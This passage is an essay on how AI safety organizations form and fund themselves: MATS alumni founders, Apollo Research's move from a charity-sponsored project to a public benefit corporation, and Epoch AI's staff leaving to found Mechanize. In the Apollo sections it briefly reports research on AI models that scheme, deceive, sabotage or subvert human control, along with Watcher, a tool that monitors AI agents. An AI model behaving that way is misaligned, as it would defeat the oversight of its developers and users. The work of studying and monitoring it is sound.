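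The program's acceptance rate also fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, according to *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025). Most of the founders counted in the 10 percent figure came from the earlier, less selective cohorts. If later cohorts produce more founders, MATS may have improved its training or may be choosing from a stronger pool.

Data on rejected applicants could help separate these explanations. Suppose MATS has 300 alumni and 30 of them became founders. If 2 percent of equally promising rejected applicants did too, about 6 of the 30 would have become founders anyway, and MATS can take credit for the other 24. If the rate among those applicants was 8 percent, MATS can take credit for only 6. The published figure of 10 percent would be the same in both cases.

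Nobody has published such a comparison. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined 17 programs and found that none had released any follow-up of rejected applicants. She proposed comparing applicants who just made the cutoff with those who just missed it, since small differences in application scores are mostly noise. Researchers could use public sources to find out who was working full time on AI safety 18 months later. They would need consent or another legal basis for using old applications, but wouldn't have to change admissions.

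The study would be difficult to run at MATS. Mentors make the final choices, so no single score separates fellows from everyone else. About 26 percent of applicants in 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, and some people who narrowly miss one cohort will get into the next. Others will join a different fellowship. Both would make the two groups more alike and could hide some of the program's effect.

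The comparison would work better for jobs than for founding. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the founding rate from 5 to 10 percent, a study would need roughly 430 people on each side of the cutoff. MATS makes about 120 offers per cohort, and many go to applicants well above the cutoff. Founders may also be concentrated among the strongest applicants, whom this method leaves out.

Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into the field sooner, and that Coefficient Giving has done detailed but unpublished studies of its results. He also opposed another commenter's suggestion to admit fellows by lottery, because it could waste scarce mentors' time when advanced AI may be only a few years away. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to a study of what past applicants did next. Such a study could also measure how many months sooner, if at all, MATS gets people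 into the field.

Until someone does it, the founders' own estimates are the best evidence. A founder of Cadenza Labs told MATS that the organization probably wouldn't have existed in any form without the program. Hoogland was more cautious, saying that something like Timaeus's agenda would probably have appeared anyway but that MATS had "probably accelerated it by more than a year". I find his answer more convincing than a flat yes or no, since Murfet already knew the mathematics and Hoogland was already moving into AI safety. A year matters a lot if Kidd is right about how soon advanced AI will arrive.

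### Starting without grants or managers

Founders from a fellowship have no grants to transfer and no track record as an organization. Sampura's founders received $6.5 million at the start, about 46 times as much as Timaeus. The field had more money in 2026 than in 2023, but Rishub Jain could also point to years of research at Google DeepMind. A recent fellow may have only one good paper and a strong reference. Funders sensibly give such founders small grants, so they have to raise money again just as they are trying to hire.

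Management experience is harder to get from a fellowship. Fellows run a project, usually with a mentor and a research manager, and rarely have to fire anyone or meet a payroll. Timaeus was fortunate that Hoogland and van Wingerden had both helped to run companies. Scientists without that background may hire the wrong first employee even if they judge research ideas very well.

Kidd thinks the field gives researchers too much status and founders too little, and that funders have sometimes held back young organizations. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he is a founder whose program trains founders. A critic replied to his article that encouraging inexperienced people to start organizations would mostly produce companies that sell training material to the big AI developers. Kidd knew of only two such companies, and about 150 organizations that he thought helped AI safety. The critic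 also thought that recent fellows understood less about why AI might be dangerous. Kidd disputed this and said their technical ability had risen.

Leap suggests a milder version of the critic's worry. A founder who understands the danger can still shift toward what customers want, especially when the first grants are small and investors are offering more. MATS's new founding track may teach people to budget and hire, but its graduates will still need a funder willing to support them after the first year.

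## Apollo Research: from sponsored nonprofit to company

Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against the people who build and use them. It launched in London in May 2023 as a project of an American charity, and in January 2026 its leaders moved it into a company with outside investors. Donations had paid for Apollo's early work, so the new company had to buy what it wanted to keep.

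### Epoch, MATS and the first team

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, had already been part of two young organizations. One was Epoch, which studies trends in AI. He was on its founding team and worked there part-time from June 2022 to April 2023, according to his CV. Apollo took up a different subject, so there was little to divide between the two organizations.

That winter Hobbhahn was also a MATS fellow, in a cohort of 58 with 17 mentors, according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*. He later told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because it is hard to find co-founders who share a research agenda and are enjoyable to work with.

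The fellowship also gave him a mentor, Evan Hubinger, who had written about how to monitor models for deception. Hubinger probably influenced Apollo's agenda as well as its founder, and he later commented that if he designed a new alignment organization, it would look much like Apollo.

Apollo started with eight people, according to its launch post. Lee Sharkey led research and strategy, Chris Akin ran operations and Dan Braun was lead engineer. Lucius Bushnaq, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer were research scientists, though Scheurer would join a few months later. Beren Millidge soon left on good terms for another opportunity. Sharkey and Millidge had both worked at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and Sharkey had also written a paper with MATS fellows. Akin had more than 15 years' experience with growing start-ups.

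Many of the eight had worked together before, so Apollo began with an almost ready-made team, although no single parent organization had employed that team. This gave Apollo a big advantage over most organizations that come out of a fellowship.

The team planned to look for deception both in how models behave and in what happens inside them. ARC Evals, the project that became METR, was testing models for a wider range of dangers, mostly by examining their behavior. Apollo called its approach "narrow and deep" and thought the field would benefit from more than one team of evaluators.

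### Donations through Rethink Priorities

Apollo's fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research charity that also handles operations for other projects. Rethink Priorities said it sponsored seven projects in 2023, including Epoch, and had five staff for this work. The arrangement gave Apollo the benefit of 501(c)(3) status from its first day, as Apollo Research (2023) told potential donors. Donors gave to Rethink Priorities and marked the money for Apollo, and Apollo Research said all of it would reach Apollo.

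According to its Manifund fundraising page, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo had about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from others by the summer of 2023. This was enough to support the existing team for about a year. Apollo wanted $600,000 more to hire three people. Hubinger gave $100,000 and Tristan Hume gave $200,000, each from a budget that Manifund let him distribute.

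Hubinger disclosed that Hobbhahn had been his mentee. Hubinger and Hume both worked at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models Apollo hoped to audit. The conflict was small because the money wasn't Anthropic's, but Apollo's early support came from the same closely connected group that funded Timaeus.

Hubinger worried that Apollo might grow too fast and that a small outside group might never get access to the best models. The second worry turned out to be mostly wrong. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's release in 2024 and published what it describes as the first evidence that leading models can scheme, meaning that they pursue a goal covertly. In 2025 it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*.

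Apollo also earned money while it was still a charitable project. According to Apollo Research, the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, hired it to develop tests for deception. But donations remained important, including a later grant of $2,178,700 (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research general support*). In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it still lacked long-term philanthropic commitments of at least $1 million a year and that its leaders were spending a lot of time fundraising.

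At its launch, Apollo had expected to leave Rethink Priorities after 6 to 12 months. It stayed for almost 32.

### The terms of the conversion

On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). It gave three main reasons. AI companies and others increasingly wanted to pay for its research and evaluations, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. It wanted to grow much larger. It also expected AI safety to become a big market and hoped to shape that market early.

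The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares. The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to take, but did not disclose how much it raised. The money was for a new product team, and donors would continue to cover part of the cost of governance work and research.

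Hobbhahn made the longer argument in a personal essay published the same day, *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026). He predicted that AI systems able to do AI research would be scaled-up versions of current ones. If so, a company that sells tools to make today's AI agents safer could learn things that also apply to far more dangerous systems. He called this assumption "very load-bearing" and said that people who reject it should reject his conclusion too. He also thought that purely theoretical research, like the Alignment Research Center's, and most AI governance work belonged in nonprofits.

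Money was a large part of his case. He expected that a safety organization could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that investors would provide the money faster than donors. That was a reasonable guess after Apollo's experience in 2024, but it looks weaker now that Coefficient Giving has made a large and very fast grant to Resolution. Apollo might have managed to grow as a nonprofit if it had waited another six months. It couldn't have known that, though, and Resolution's founders had unusually long track records.

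Apollo reserved the third and sixth board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so only one mission director could serve. Apollo chose Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement even though he thought refusing would cost him his shares.

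Kokotajlo has shown that he will give up money for a principle, which is probably the most important qualification for the job. But the other two directors can outvote him, and on a board of six, the other four could still outvote the two mission directors. Apollo did not mention a veto or explain who can remove a mission director. The special mandate does protect a director who votes against a profitable deal, and a mission director would see the company's plans early enough to object. Apollo said it was still working on other safeguards.

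### Why the company had to pay

US law lets a charity sell its property to private owners, but not for less than it is worth. The people who run a 501(c)(3) organization may not use its assets to enrich themselves, and any benefit to other private parties must be incidental to its charitable purpose. Without these rules, founders could raise tax-deductible donations, build something valuable and transfer it to a company they owned. A sale at a fair price leaves the charity with as much as it had before, and the charity must spend the proceeds on its charitable purpose.

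Someone with substantial influence over a charity who buys something from it for less than it is worth must return the difference and pay a tax of 25 percent of that difference. If the person doesn't correct the deal in time, they owe another 200 percent of the difference. Managers who knowingly approve the deal may owe tax too. A sale is much easier to defend if board members with no stake in it approve the price, rely on good evidence such as an independent appraisal, and write down their reasons at the time.

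In an example with invented figures, donors give a project $4 million. It spends $3.2 million on research that it publishes for anyone to use and $800,000 on testing software, which an outside firm values at $1 million. If the founders' new company pays $1 million for the software, the charity loses nothing. If the company pays only $400,000, its owners gain $600,000 at the charity's expense. Founders who hold 75 percent of the shares would receive $450,000 of that gain. The $600,000 shortfall would have to go back to the charity, and the first tax on it would be $150,000.

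The company does not have to repay the donors' $4 million in either case. The charity spent that money on the work the donors wanted, and most of the results are public.

Apollo said it hired "a leading external IP valuation firm" to value the intellectual property (IP) it wanted to transfer, and then bought the IP at that value. This is the right procedure, but outsiders can't check the result because Apollo's announcement leaves out the price, the valuer's name and who approved the sale for the nonprofit. An appraiser can value software by estimating what it would cost to rebuild, what similar software has sold for or how much income it will bring in. These methods can give very different answers for a product that has no customers yet, and Apollo, the buyer, chose the valuer.

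It isn't clear which organization sold the property. Apollo referred only to "the non-profit entity", which could mean Rethink Priorities or a separate body set up for Apollo. If Rethink Priorities was the seller, its board had a strong reason to examine the price, because a bad deal could have endangered its charitable status.

A price for intellectual property also leaves out much of what attracted the investors, a team that had tested leading models and had good contacts at the companies that made them. Donations had paid for those years of experience, but a charity can't charge a company for hiring its employees.

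The nonprofit could have asked for shares in the new company instead of a fixed price. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its nonprofit parent received about 26 percent of the company. Shares would have let Apollo's nonprofit benefit if the company became very valuable, but they could also have become worthless. Cash was safer, and the nonprofit could spend it on AI safety immediately.

### What donors could expect

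Donors to a charity don't become investors, but they can fairly expect it to spend their money as promised, get a proper price for anything it sells, and use what is left for the same purpose. They can also expect it to tell them about plans that might have changed their decision to give.

Apollo's record on that last point is good. It said in 2026 that it had been open with foundations about a possible conversion and had discussed the idea publicly since 2023. Its launch post supports this, since Apollo wrote there that it was considering becoming a PBC, depending on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that made AI safer. The Manifund page went further, telling donors that Apollo planned to become a PBC within a year. Marcus Abramovitch, who recommended Apollo to other donors there, said he would prefer a nonprofit to a company selling audits, but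 he supported the project anyway.

Someone who gave through Manifund therefore has little reason to complain about the conversion itself. A donor who relied on the launch post has a slightly better case, because Apollo sounded much more reluctant there. It wrote that "in an optimal world" philanthropic or public money would pay for everything, and that trying to maximize profits from audits would create "obvious perverse incentives". In 2023 Apollo treated becoming a company mainly as something to consider if donations fell short, but by 2026 it was presenting this as the best way to achieve its mission. Apollo could reasonably change its mind as circumstances changed, but a donor could have accepted a company as a fallback without agreeing that it was the best option.

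Hobbhahn has suggested a better arrangement for future founders, in which a funder pays for six months of exploration and the payment becomes shares if the team forms a company or a donation if it forms a nonprofit. Apollo's early donors had no such agreement, so although they took the risk of backing an untested team, any profit will go to people who arrived later or worked there.

Luthien, another AI safety nonprofit, also decided to become a PBC in 2026. It had joined a start-up program that accepts only for-profit companies, and it was still waiting for the IRS to decide on its tax status. Luthien said it had contacted every organization and individual who had supported the nonprofit. Apollo's announcement mentions discussions with foundations but not with individual donors.

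The future of Apollo's remaining charitable funds was undecided in January 2026. Apollo said the money would support the nonprofit's mission, for example by helping to build the field of evaluations or by paying for research on scheming. Apollo works on both subjects, and charity law doesn't forbid grants to companies for charitable work, but a grant to the company would partly undo the separation that the sale had created. Independent researchers would be a safer choice, and a public account of where the money went would help.

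### Selling to the companies it tests

Apollo's first product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write and run code. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, Watcher checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks risky ones, such as an unrequested change to a live system. Many potential customers use AI agents but don't develop them. But Apollo said in January that it would give priority to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", and the leading developers are also the companies whose models it evaluates.

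A company that dislikes an evaluation could cancel its subscription or buy a competitor's product. Accounting firms have had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting to the listed companies they audit, but no such law covers AI evaluators.

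Watcher could also bias Apollo in the opposite direction. Customers have more reason to buy a monitoring tool if they think AI agents are dangerous, so Apollo could profit from alarming results. The two pressures won't fully cancel out, because an evaluator might be lenient with an important customer's models and exaggerate the danger from everyone else's.

Two months before the conversion, Apollo published some of its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo asks the companies it evaluates for fair market pay, but refuses work where the pay depends on the result. It doesn't accept grants or investments from them, and it keeps employees with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. METR is stricter and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

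Those rules deal well with evaluation fees, but they don't obviously cover product sales, since a Watcher subscription is neither a grant nor an investment. Apollo has a separate product team, which should help if the evaluators don't know who the customers are and aren't paid based on sales. A simpler rule would be not to sell Watcher to any company whose models Apollo tests. Apollo would lose some of its most advanced customers, but far more businesses use AI agents than train frontier models. With enough customers among the former, Apollo would depend less on the AI companies than it did when it sold only evaluations.

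Hobbhahn worries about a slower kind of damage, which he calls "getting pulled sideways". An organization starts by selling safety tests, and then its customers ask for tests of general ability or environments for training their models. These are more profitable, so the organization does more of them. Each step is easy to justify because the extra income could pay for safety work. He wrote that he was personally concerned about this kind of motivated reasoning.

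One reader of his essay pointed out that a safety monitor might mostly make AI more reliable for business, which would make AI companies more profitable and encourage them to build faster. Hobbhahn replied that good monitors probably would make commercial AI more useful but were unlikely to advance the most capable models. Another reader argued that successful start-ups often abandon their first idea, so Apollo should build whatever sells and return to safety later with more money. That may be good business advice, but Hobbhahn wants to avoid this kind of drift away from safety.

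So far Apollo's research hasn't drifted that way. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that the company's research had moved from evaluations to what it calls the science of scheming, the study of whether and how future models will come to deceive people. Evaluations are now its second priority. AI companies are more likely to pay for a test of next month's model than for a theory about models that don't exist yet, so this was not an obvious way to increase income. But the company had owned the work for less than four months by then, and commercial pressure usually grows as investors wait for a return.

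### Inside OpenAI

Apollo has continued to test models before release. It says that in September 2026 it examined a nearly final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. It had three days, and could read the model's written reasoning on only two of them. Testers can't learn much in that time about how a model came to behave as it does, or about what it does when its developer's own staff use it.

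Later that month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out a more ambitious approach. Outside evaluators would work within an AI company, examine its training and internal use of models, and publicly report whether its safety claims were true. Leaders of AI companies had just promised evaluators the kind of access employees have.

On November 16 OpenAI named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo were to spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They would investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

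Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI has something removed or refuses to confirm it, Apollo may explain how that limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the project but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

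The arrangement soon led to a public dispute. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's description a mischaracterization.

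If Meinke is right, Apollo may be able to say something about the first of its four subjects and very little about the others. Transluce, a nonprofit, also said its access was not comparable to an employee's, so Apollo's new legal form is unlikely to have caused the problem.

The complaint is some evidence that becoming a company hasn't made Apollo timid. OpenAI has been one of its closest research partners since 2024 and is a potential customer, yet Apollo criticized it less than three weeks into a four-month project. But criticizing the terms of access is easier than publishing a finding that could delay a major release, so Apollo's two reports will be a harder test, especially if OpenAI wants to remove the evidence behind a serious conclusion.

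## Epoch AI and Mechanize: founders who left with a different aim

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI models, chips and data centers and uses it to forecast where the technology is going. In April 2025 one of its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, and two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. Most of Epoch's money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety, and some people in the field felt betrayed.

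### From volunteers to a nonprofit

Epoch started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who thought the AI industry had too much hype and too little data, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. They estimated the computing power used to train more than 100 AI models. Their paper on the results, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, came out in early 2022 and got press coverage, and the group became an organization that year.

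Epoch AI had seven founders: Besiroglu, Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Anson Ho and Marius Hobbhahn, who later started Apollo Research. Sevilla became the director. The founders wanted to help funders, policymakers and researchers judge when AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The first jobs they advertised paid $60,000 to $80,000.

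The argument over whether Epoch's work speeds up AI began when Epoch launched. A reader of the launch announcement worried that research on AI's rapid growth might encourage people to build bigger models. A team member replied that they had at least three times dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to something. But he also thought AI safety had become too secretive, and that big companies already had huge incentives to scale up.

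Rethink Priorities was Epoch's fiscal sponsor from the start. IAPS, an AI policy group with the same sponsor, relies on Rethink Priorities' operations department and answers to its board, and Epoch presumably had a similar arrangement. Epoch seems to have left Rethink Priorities in early 2025. An old version of Epoch AI's donor list, *Our Funding*, already describes Epoch as a 501(c)(3) organization, and the latest gifts on that list date from January 2025.

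Neither Epoch nor Rethink Priorities seems to have published the terms of Epoch's exit. Those terms could matter to the dispute over Mechanize. If Rethink Priorities owned the staff's work, as sponsors usually do, Epoch could charge a departing employee for it only if the exit agreement had transferred ownership to Epoch.

### A company to automate work

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced in *Mechanize, Inc* on April 17 that they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". They expected most of AI's value to come from doing ordinary jobs rather than from brilliant discoveries. They put the potential market at the $18 trillion a year that American workers earn, or about $60 trillion worldwide. They wanted to bring about the resulting abundance "as soon as possible".

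Mechanize began with software because code is easy to grade. Each of its training environments consists of an instruction, a working body of code and a grader that checks whether an AI agent has done the task, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). An AI company runs its agent through many such tasks and adjusts the model to make whatever earned a good grade more likely. In May 2026 Mechanize released a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

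Mechanize's first investors included Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub; Daniel Gross, then at Safe Superintelligence; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas. Marcus Abramovitch, who had recommended Apollo to donors in 2023, also invested. According to the news site LatestLY, the announcement on X also named Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The version now on Mechanize's website does not mention him.

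### Reactions inside and outside Epoch

According to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another X user saw the launch as nearly confirming that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on more capable AI.

Epoch shared the announcement and wished the founders luck, which some critics took as an endorsement. Sevilla wrote that he personally favored faster AI development, partly because some of his older relatives might benefit only if AI advanced soon. He would not accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15 percent to 1 percent, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He had helped start Epoch to learn about the risks and had grown more skeptical of them. He added that his staff held a range of views and that he was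 staying at Epoch.

Some forum participants called this selfish. Others answered that most people care more about their own families than about strangers, and that nobody would have complained about Sevilla doing so if he had wanted AI to slow down. The second group has a point, because his critics were really objecting to his judgment of the risk.

Sevilla replied more formally in June, in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). He wrote that Besiroglu and three other employees had left for Mechanize, one more than the announcement had named. "We are not a company incubator," he said, but he thought it natural for staff to grow in directions beyond Epoch. He said the staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would be good for society, and that Epoch itself was neutral.

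One of Mechanize's investors defended it on different grounds, saying he was much more worried about AI that could replace top scientists than about AI that did ordinary jobs. A critic replied that nobody could automate the whole economy without also making it easier to build superhuman AI researchers. The critic's argument looks stronger for a company that began with software engineering, which is a large part of AI research.

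### Whether donors paid for the idea

Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $13.3 million by the time Mechanize launched, so its grants almost certainly paid part of the founders' salaries at Epoch. Barnett had already left, but Dyos reported that Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so". If each earned $180,000 a year, an invented figure, Epoch would have paid them $30,000 together for a month in which they also had their own company.

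The founders' work at Epoch was close to Mechanize's business. Epoch had studied what would happen if AI automated remote work, and had run pilot tests of AI on software engineering and remote jobs. While they worked there, Epoch also published an essay arguing that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, which is what Mechanize is betting on.

There is no public evidence that Mechanize took tests, data or code from Epoch. One forum participant claimed that the founders had basically built the company while working at Epoch, but then conceded that this was too strong and that he had no definite evidence for it.

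Barnett denied the accusation. He wrote that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that paid for his work had never mentioned slowing AI down. He also thought it absurd that a past donor's views should bind an employee forever.

A critic replied that "meaningful" was open to broad interpretation. Barnett's denial also doesn't cover knowledge, which was probably the most valuable thing the founders took. They had spent years learning what AI could and couldn't do, which is very useful for deciding which training environments to build.

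The objections donors could fairly make depend on what they thought they were funding. Another critic first wrote that Epoch's funders wanted to slow AI development, then corrected this to say they wanted to understand AI trends to make the technology safer. Under the corrected description, the donors got the research they paid for, and Epoch published most of it. A general grant also pays for what employees learn, and no funder can stop them from taking that knowledge to their next job.

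The donors have a stronger complaint if Epoch could have charged for something and didn't. Epoch AI says that when employees want to make money from work they did there, it "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price". It mentions no such deal with Mechanize. A deal may have been unnecessary, since anyone can use published research for free, but Epoch could have answered the question by saying so.

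### Epoch's reputation

Mechanize's announcement doesn't mention Epoch, but almost every news report introduced Besiroglu as Epoch's co-founder. Abramovitch said he had invested because the team had thought more deeply about AI than anyone else he knew. They had shared much of that thinking in Epoch's papers and podcasts. Without a product, they must have relied heavily on the reputation they had built there.

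This is normal for a spin-out. Miles Brundage also relied on his years at OpenAI when he launched AVERI, and people had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's founders and the trust of safety-minded donors. But Brundage's new work was unlikely to make anyone doubt OpenAI's research, whereas after Mechanize launched, some people wondered whether Epoch's forecasts had been serving a commercial purpose all along.

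Epoch's reputation had already suffered that winter because of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had commissioned it and was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding to the people who contributed problems only if they asked. It later called this a mistake and promised to tell all contributors in future and to keep ownership of its benchmarks. If people trusted Epoch less by the summer of 2025, the reason could have been either FrontierMath or the Mechanize spin-out.

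### Epoch's funding and clients since the split

The most serious criticism on the forums was that the move could damage trust between people who had never worked for Mechanize or Epoch. Critics argued that researchers talk freely to a forecasting group because they expect it to use what it learns for the common good. If its staff can leave and make money from that knowledge, they said, researchers will tell the next group less.

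Epoch AI publishes its larger grants and contracts in *Funders*. The table lists all of those from Coefficient Giving.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath improvements |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
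| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Data center tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The $8.5 million grant in April 2025 is weak evidence of how Coefficient Giving reacted to Mechanize. The funder had probably settled most of the details with Epoch before Mechanize launched, since even its unusually fast grant to Resolution took six weeks. The October 2026 grant is much better evidence. Coefficient Giving had 18 months to think about what had happened, and then gave Epoch 2.7 times as much as before. The new grant may have to last longer, and the field had more money by then, but a funder that felt cheated would have been very unlikely to make it.

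Large gifts from individuals did fall. In January 2025, Jaan Tallinn, Likith Govindaiah and Leopold Aschenbrenner together gave $1.2 million. Since the split, the donor list shows only one individual, Girish Sastry, who gave $100,000 for research on robotics. But the list leaves out gifts under $70,000, and individuals often give irregularly. Tallinn also seems to still support Epoch, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from him, granted Epoch $646,000 in 2026.

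Epoch's clients stayed too. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European AI Office all paid it for work in 2026. But clients can protect themselves with a contract, unlike a researcher chatting at a conference. Epoch also gets much of its data from public sources, so it would suffer less than an organization like METR if people became more guarded.

### Hiring people who worry less about AI

A group that forecasts AI needs people who disagree about its risks. If everyone expects a catastrophe, they may not notice when the evidence for one is weak, and readers who don't expect one will ignore their results. Several forum participants worried that Mechanize would make it harder for such groups to hire people who are less concerned about the risks, because employers would wonder whether those hires planned to start a similar company.

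Some commenters recommended hiring for shared values. There are no published figures on whether anyone followed this advice, and an employer who rejects an applicant for that reason is unlikely to announce it. Epoch itself appears not to have followed it, since it still describes its staff as divided and itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch the $22.7 million even though Epoch's director had publicly explained why he wanted faster development.

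Testing applicants' opinions would not have helped Epoch either, because it knew what Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil thought. Barnett had argued openly against the usual case for AI risk, and the other two had expressed doubts about it. Funders could have learned their views from Epoch's podcast.

### Google hires the founder

When Mechanize launched, some forum participants thought its critics were taking it too seriously. They pointed out that start-ups with enormous ambitions usually fail, and that many larger companies were already trying to automate work.

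Later events have undermined this argument. In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. That August, Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion to hire some of its roughly 35 employees and license its technology, Dina wrote, citing Business Insider. That price would be about $43 million per Mechanize employee and 113 times what Open Philanthropy had given Epoch before the launch. The price of the final deal is unclear. By September Besiroglu was working at Google DeepMind, more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly followed him, and Guive Assadi was running what remained of the company, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

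The price doesn't show how much Mechanize sped up AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) explains that Google wanted help because its coding agents had fallen behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Helping a company catch up may not advance the frontier at all, though it does put more pressure on the leading companies. But Google clearly thought the team could improve its models, which is what the critics had feared.

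### Waiting periods and other remedies

One participant in the forum debate suggested a time limit on the duty that Barnett had called absurd. Governments often restrict what officials can do soon after leaving office, so that nobody suspects them of using a public job for private gain. The participant imagined a lawyer who trains for years at an environmental charity and then takes a well-paid job with a timber company. Many people would think badly of the lawyer, even if no contract forbade the move. The participant would probably have cleared Barnett but still thought the norm worth having.

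A waiting period would be hard to enforce in California, where courts rarely uphold non-competes. A nonprofit there would have to rely on a promise or pay people to wait. Paying four employees for six months at $180,000 a year would cost $360,000, enough to employ two researchers for a year. The nonprofit would also have to decide which jobs the restriction covers. METR has lost staff to Anthropic, and Epoch itself builds tests for OpenAI, so a ban on helping AI companies would cover much of the field's ordinary business. A waiting period might also put off good applicants, who can already earn more elsewhere.

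A less demanding option is for employees to agree to tell their director when they start planning a company or talking to investors. The director could then move them off any project that the company might profit from. Besiroglu and Erdil, for example, might have been moved off Epoch's tests of remote work. It isn't public when they told Sevilla about Mechanize or whether he changed their duties. The main drawback is that an employee may lose interesting work or a promotion by reporting a plan that comes to nothing, as early plans often do. People will put off telling their employer unless they trust it not to punish them.

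Funders could also add a clause about unspent money to their grants. In early 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, and one forum participant asked whether it should offer to return any remaining money if its outlook changed before then. Another asked whether, by the same reasoning, 80,000 Hours would owe refunds because it had shifted its focus to AI. A clause would settle such questions in advance, but it would give funders more power over groups that are supposed to report what they find. Epoch already gets most of its donations from Coefficient Giving.

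The easiest remedy is for an organization to say plainly what it stands for. Much of the anger came from people who had taken Epoch for an AI safety group. The mistake was understandable, because Epoch had raised money and recruited on a forum where many readers cared about AI risk. Epoch is much clearer on its current funding page. It says it works on projects that may speed up or slow down AI, as long as their main purpose is to inform the public, and that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. Donors who dislike either policy can now find out before giving.

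## What studies of other industries say about spin-offs

Economists have studied spin-offs in industries with hundreds or thousands of new companies, and have followed some of them for decades. They usually define a spin-off as a company founded by people from an existing firm in the same industry. Anthropic fits this definition well. METR fits it loosely, because the group it left did a different kind of work, and planned releases like the Safe AI Forum don't fit it at all.

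The American car industry is the classic example. *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit* (Klepper, 2007) traced the origin of every company that entered the industry between 1895 and 1966. Klepper concluded that the industry gathered around Detroit because four early companies succeeded and their employees founded many more successful companies in the area. *Entry by Spinoffs* (Klepper and Sleeper, 2005) examined every laser maker that entered the market up to 1994 and found that spin-offs inherit knowledge from their parent companies that shapes them from the start.

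### Why people leave

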